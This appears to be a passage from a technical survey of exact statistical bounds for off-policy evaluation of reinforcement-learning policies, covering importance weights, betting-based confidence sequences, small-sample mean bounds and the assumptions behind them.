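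Knowing the variance does not help much when the variance is large. In the 20-step example, σ is about 141. With the constants in Thomas's version, the interval from 10,000 trajectories extends about 35 on either side of the estimate. Reducing that to 0.1 would take over a billion trajectories. Median-of-means is a good estimator when σ is moderate, and it protects against a few extreme values, but it cannot recover information from weights that are missing from the sample.

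Hammouda and colleagues ask how much a tester has to know to get a finite interval when σ is unknown. Let ξ be the distance of an observation from the mean, divided by σ, so that ξ² averages 1. They define a number α between 0 and 1 as the largest γ for which

E[ξ² × 1(ξ² ≤ nγ / ln(1/δ))] ≥ γ

where the indicator 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to appear in the sample. (It is unrelated to the tail index.) The best possible interval has a length of order σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)), so nα acts as an effective sample size.

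In the 20-step example with 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, α is about 0.0018. Only weights up to 175 count, because larger ones are too rare, and the effective sample size is about 18.

The main result is that a tester cannot learn α from the data. To build the interval, the tester must supply a lower limit on α. If that limit is too high, the interval loses its coverage guarantee, and if it is low, the interval must be long even when the data are well behaved. The proof uses a rare component with probability ln(1/δ)/n. At n = 200 and δ = 0.05, this component is 1.5% of the population, so a sample contains three observations from it on average, but about 5% of samples contain none.

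In simulations with increasingly unbalanced mixtures, Student's t and an earlier robust interval both undercovered, while the new interval stayed at or above nominal coverage. Hammouda and colleagues supplied a limit of 0.25 throughout. The theorem may not apply to the hardest mixture, for which they set α to 0.1, so the new interval's good coverage there is an empirical result. The more useful lesson for a safety test is that a symmetric interval around a robust estimate requires an assumption about the tail that the data cannot confirm.

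### Bounds from betting

A different family of exact bounds comes from an imaginary game. To test whether the mean could be m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the values will be higher. After each weighted return X, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the mean really is m, each factor averages 1 and the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. The tester therefore rejects every m at which the wealth reaches 1/δ, and the smallest m that survives is the lower bound.

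The gambler's wealth must never become negative. Since X is at least 0, keeping λ below 1/m ensures this. A very large weighted return only increases the wealth, so the bound needs no maximum weight. A gambler who bets that the values will be lower multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ(X − m), which a single large X could make negative. This bet therefore needs a known maximum for X, in line with Bahadur and Savage.

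Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this method for values in a known range, and Karampatziakis and colleagues applied it to reweighted rewards. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend it in several ways for problems with one decision per record. The argument also covers whole trajectories, because it requires only that the weighted returns are nonnegative and have the same mean given the past.

In the rare-action example, suppose the gambler always bets half the maximum, so λ = 0.5/m. If the harmful action never appears in 500 trials, the rescored bound on the cost is 0.505. This is tighter than the empirical-Bernstein bound of 0.517 and needs no cap. It is also never wrong with 500 trials, because observing a harmful action only raises it.

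The logarithmic-smoothing bound is a betting bound. If the bet is λ/(1 + λm), each factor becomes (1 + λX)/(1 + λm), and solving for m gives the formula from the previous section. With λ = 1/√500, that bet is only about 2% of the maximum. Such small bets suit weighted returns that vary a great deal, but the returns in this data did not vary at all, which is why logarithmic smoothing gave an upper bound of 0.64.

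A poor bet loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, as long as each bet depends only on earlier data. The rule that Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend sets each bet using the variance of the values seen so far, betting less when the variance is high, and limits the bet to a fraction of the maximum, such as one half. A tester who bets can use each trajectory to set later bets and still count it towards the bound, whereas a tester who caps the data has to set some trajectories aside to choose the cap.

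They also let the tester subtract a model's prediction of the reward, which reduces the variance if the predictions are good. This can produce negative values, so they limit the prediction and with it the size of the bet. In their simulations, where rewards were easy to predict, a looser limit on the prediction gave narrower intervals in large samples and wider ones in small samples.

### Checking the data as they arrive

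The 5% limit covers the gambler's chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, at any sample size. Betting bounds are therefore valid at all sample sizes simultaneously, and statisticians call such a series of bounds a confidence sequence. An ordinary interval, even an exact one, loses its guarantee if the tester finds the result inconclusive and collects more data, because the sample size then depends on the data. With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the bound after every trajectory and deploy the policy as soon as it clears the threshold.

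Repeated checks of a single evaluation policy therefore no longer add up to an error rate of kδ over k rounds. A search that proposes a new policy each round still needs a share of δ and unused test data for each policy.

The old policy may also change while it collects data, for example because it is learning. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow this as long as each decision's probabilities are known and depend only on the past. This rules out data from algorithms that always take the action with the highest estimated upper limit, since they never randomise.

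Because the bound holds at every sample size, it is somewhat looser at any particular one. Its width shrinks at best like √(ln ln n / n) instead of 1/√n, and only if the weighted rewards have finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the lower bound is still valid but rises more slowly.

### A bound for small samples

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, consider Anderson's bound arguably the best earlier choice for samples of only a few dozen observations. They describe a new family of upper bounds on the mean and prove that each guarantees coverage for any distribution with a known upper limit.

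The user picks a function T that ranks samples from low to high. A program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each observation to stand for its unknown position within the true distribution. Among all samples that rank no higher than the real one, it finds the one that implies the largest mean. It repeats the draw and the search, typically 10,000 times, and takes the 95% quantile of those means as the upper bound. With 50 observations, this takes a few seconds.

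If T is Anderson's bound, the new bound is at least as tight as Anderson's on every sample. If the data can only be 0 or 1 and T is the average, the new bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a proportion. In simulations with three distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the new bound was tighter on average than Hoeffding's and the empirical-Bernstein bound, and ranking samples by the average of their squared values made it even tighter. Student's t had an error rate above 5% in small samples for two of the three distributions.

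The bound from Phan and colleagues improves on Anderson's only when both ends of the range are known. A lower bound on weighted returns uses the lower end, 0, but the upper end may be in the billions, so the gain on raw weighted returns is probably negligible. A cap fixed in advance would supply a usable upper end. Phan and colleagues suggest safe reinforcement learning as an application because reweighted averages stay skewed well beyond 30 observations, but their simulations do not include importance weights.

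### The cost in data

When the data are plentiful and have light tails, exact bounds need only modestly more data than Student's t bound to achieve the same width. At δ = 0.05, the t bound lies 1.64 standard errors below the average. The empirical-Bernstein bound lies 2.72 standard errors below it once the range term is negligible, so it needs about 2.7 times as much data. A betting bound tuned to one sample size lies about 2.45 standard errors below and needs 2.2 times as much. These ratios shrink as δ decreases. At δ = 0.001, the empirical-Bernstein bound needs only 1.6 times as much data as the t bound.

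The range term makes the exact bound loose when samples are small. In the capped bound, it exceeds the variance term until n reaches about 10(c/s_Y)², which is 4,000 trajectories if the cap is 20 times the standard deviation. The range term therefore explains much of the gap between the exact bound and BCa in the policy-improvement experiments with 50 trajectories.

Heavy tails narrow the gap on lower bounds, because they make Student's t cautious as well. If every trajectory in the 20-step example has a return of 1, typical 95% lower bounds from 10,000 trajectories are:

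| Method | Lower bound (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −1,560 |
| Empirical-Bernstein | −110 |
| Anderson | 0.03 |
| Capped empirical-Bernstein, cap of 20 | 0.10 |
| Student's t | 0.26 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.27 |

On these data, the best exact bound, a betting bound, is as tight as Student's t and also guarantees coverage. A tester who needs a lower bound on nonnegative returns therefore gains little by using Student's t instead on similar data.

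BCa's tightness is harder for exact bounds to match. In Thomas's three tasks, BCa with self-normalised weights gave the tightest bounds, followed by BCa and Student's t without self-normalisation. Among the exact bounds, the capped bound was almost always the tightest. Anderson's bound was tighter only in some tests with too few trajectories for either to be of much use. Thomas did not test betting bounds. Part of BCa's lead comes from errors and bias rather than efficiency, as the comparisons with a worse new policy showed.

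With enough data, the exact bound can still show that a new policy is better than the old one. From 100,000 advertising trajectories, Thomas's capped bound gave a lower limit of 0.00447 on the new policy's click rate, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.00432. The capped theorem allows data from more than one old policy, and a tenth of these trajectories came from a second one that chose advertisements at random.

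### What an exact bound still assumes

All these guarantees require correct importance weights, so the tester must know the old policy's probability of taking each recorded action. Small errors multiply along a trajectory. If every recorded probability is 5% too low, a 20-step weight is 2.8 times too large, and a lower bound on the return can settle far above the true value as data accumulate. If the tester estimates the old policy's probabilities from the log, the bound is no longer exact. Records of a doctor's past decisions, for example, don't include these probabilities, so an exact test cannot use them as they stand.

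The assumed limits on the return must also hold for every possible outcome. If an outcome can be worse than the assumed worst case, rescaling the return to lie between 0 and 1 fails, and so does rescoring harm as 1 − C.

Most of the inequalities require independent trajectories. If each patient appears in the data as ten nearly identical records, the bound is computed as if there were ten times as many patients. Betting bounds require only that each new weighted return have the same mean given everything that came before. Carry-over from one trajectory to the next can violate even this weaker condition. Thomas sets such complications aside in his advertising task, where many users' visits overlap in time and a user may return after any length of absence.

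Some exact bounds also depend on a simulation. Phan and colleagues compute a quantile from random draws, and Kuzborskij and colleagues approximate the terms of their self-normalised bound by simulation because exact calculation can be too slow when there are many actions. Both describe how to allow for the simulation error. Kuzborskij and colleagues use an empirical-Bernstein bound to decide when to stop the simulation, and each convergence check uses up a little of δ. If a tester doesn't allow for the simulation error, the bound is only approximate, though more computing time can make that error arbitrarily small.

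More computing time does not solve the problem of non-stationarity. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also derive bounds for a policy whose expected reward changes over time. These bounds cover the average expected reward over the period in the data, but not after deployment, when the environment may have changed.
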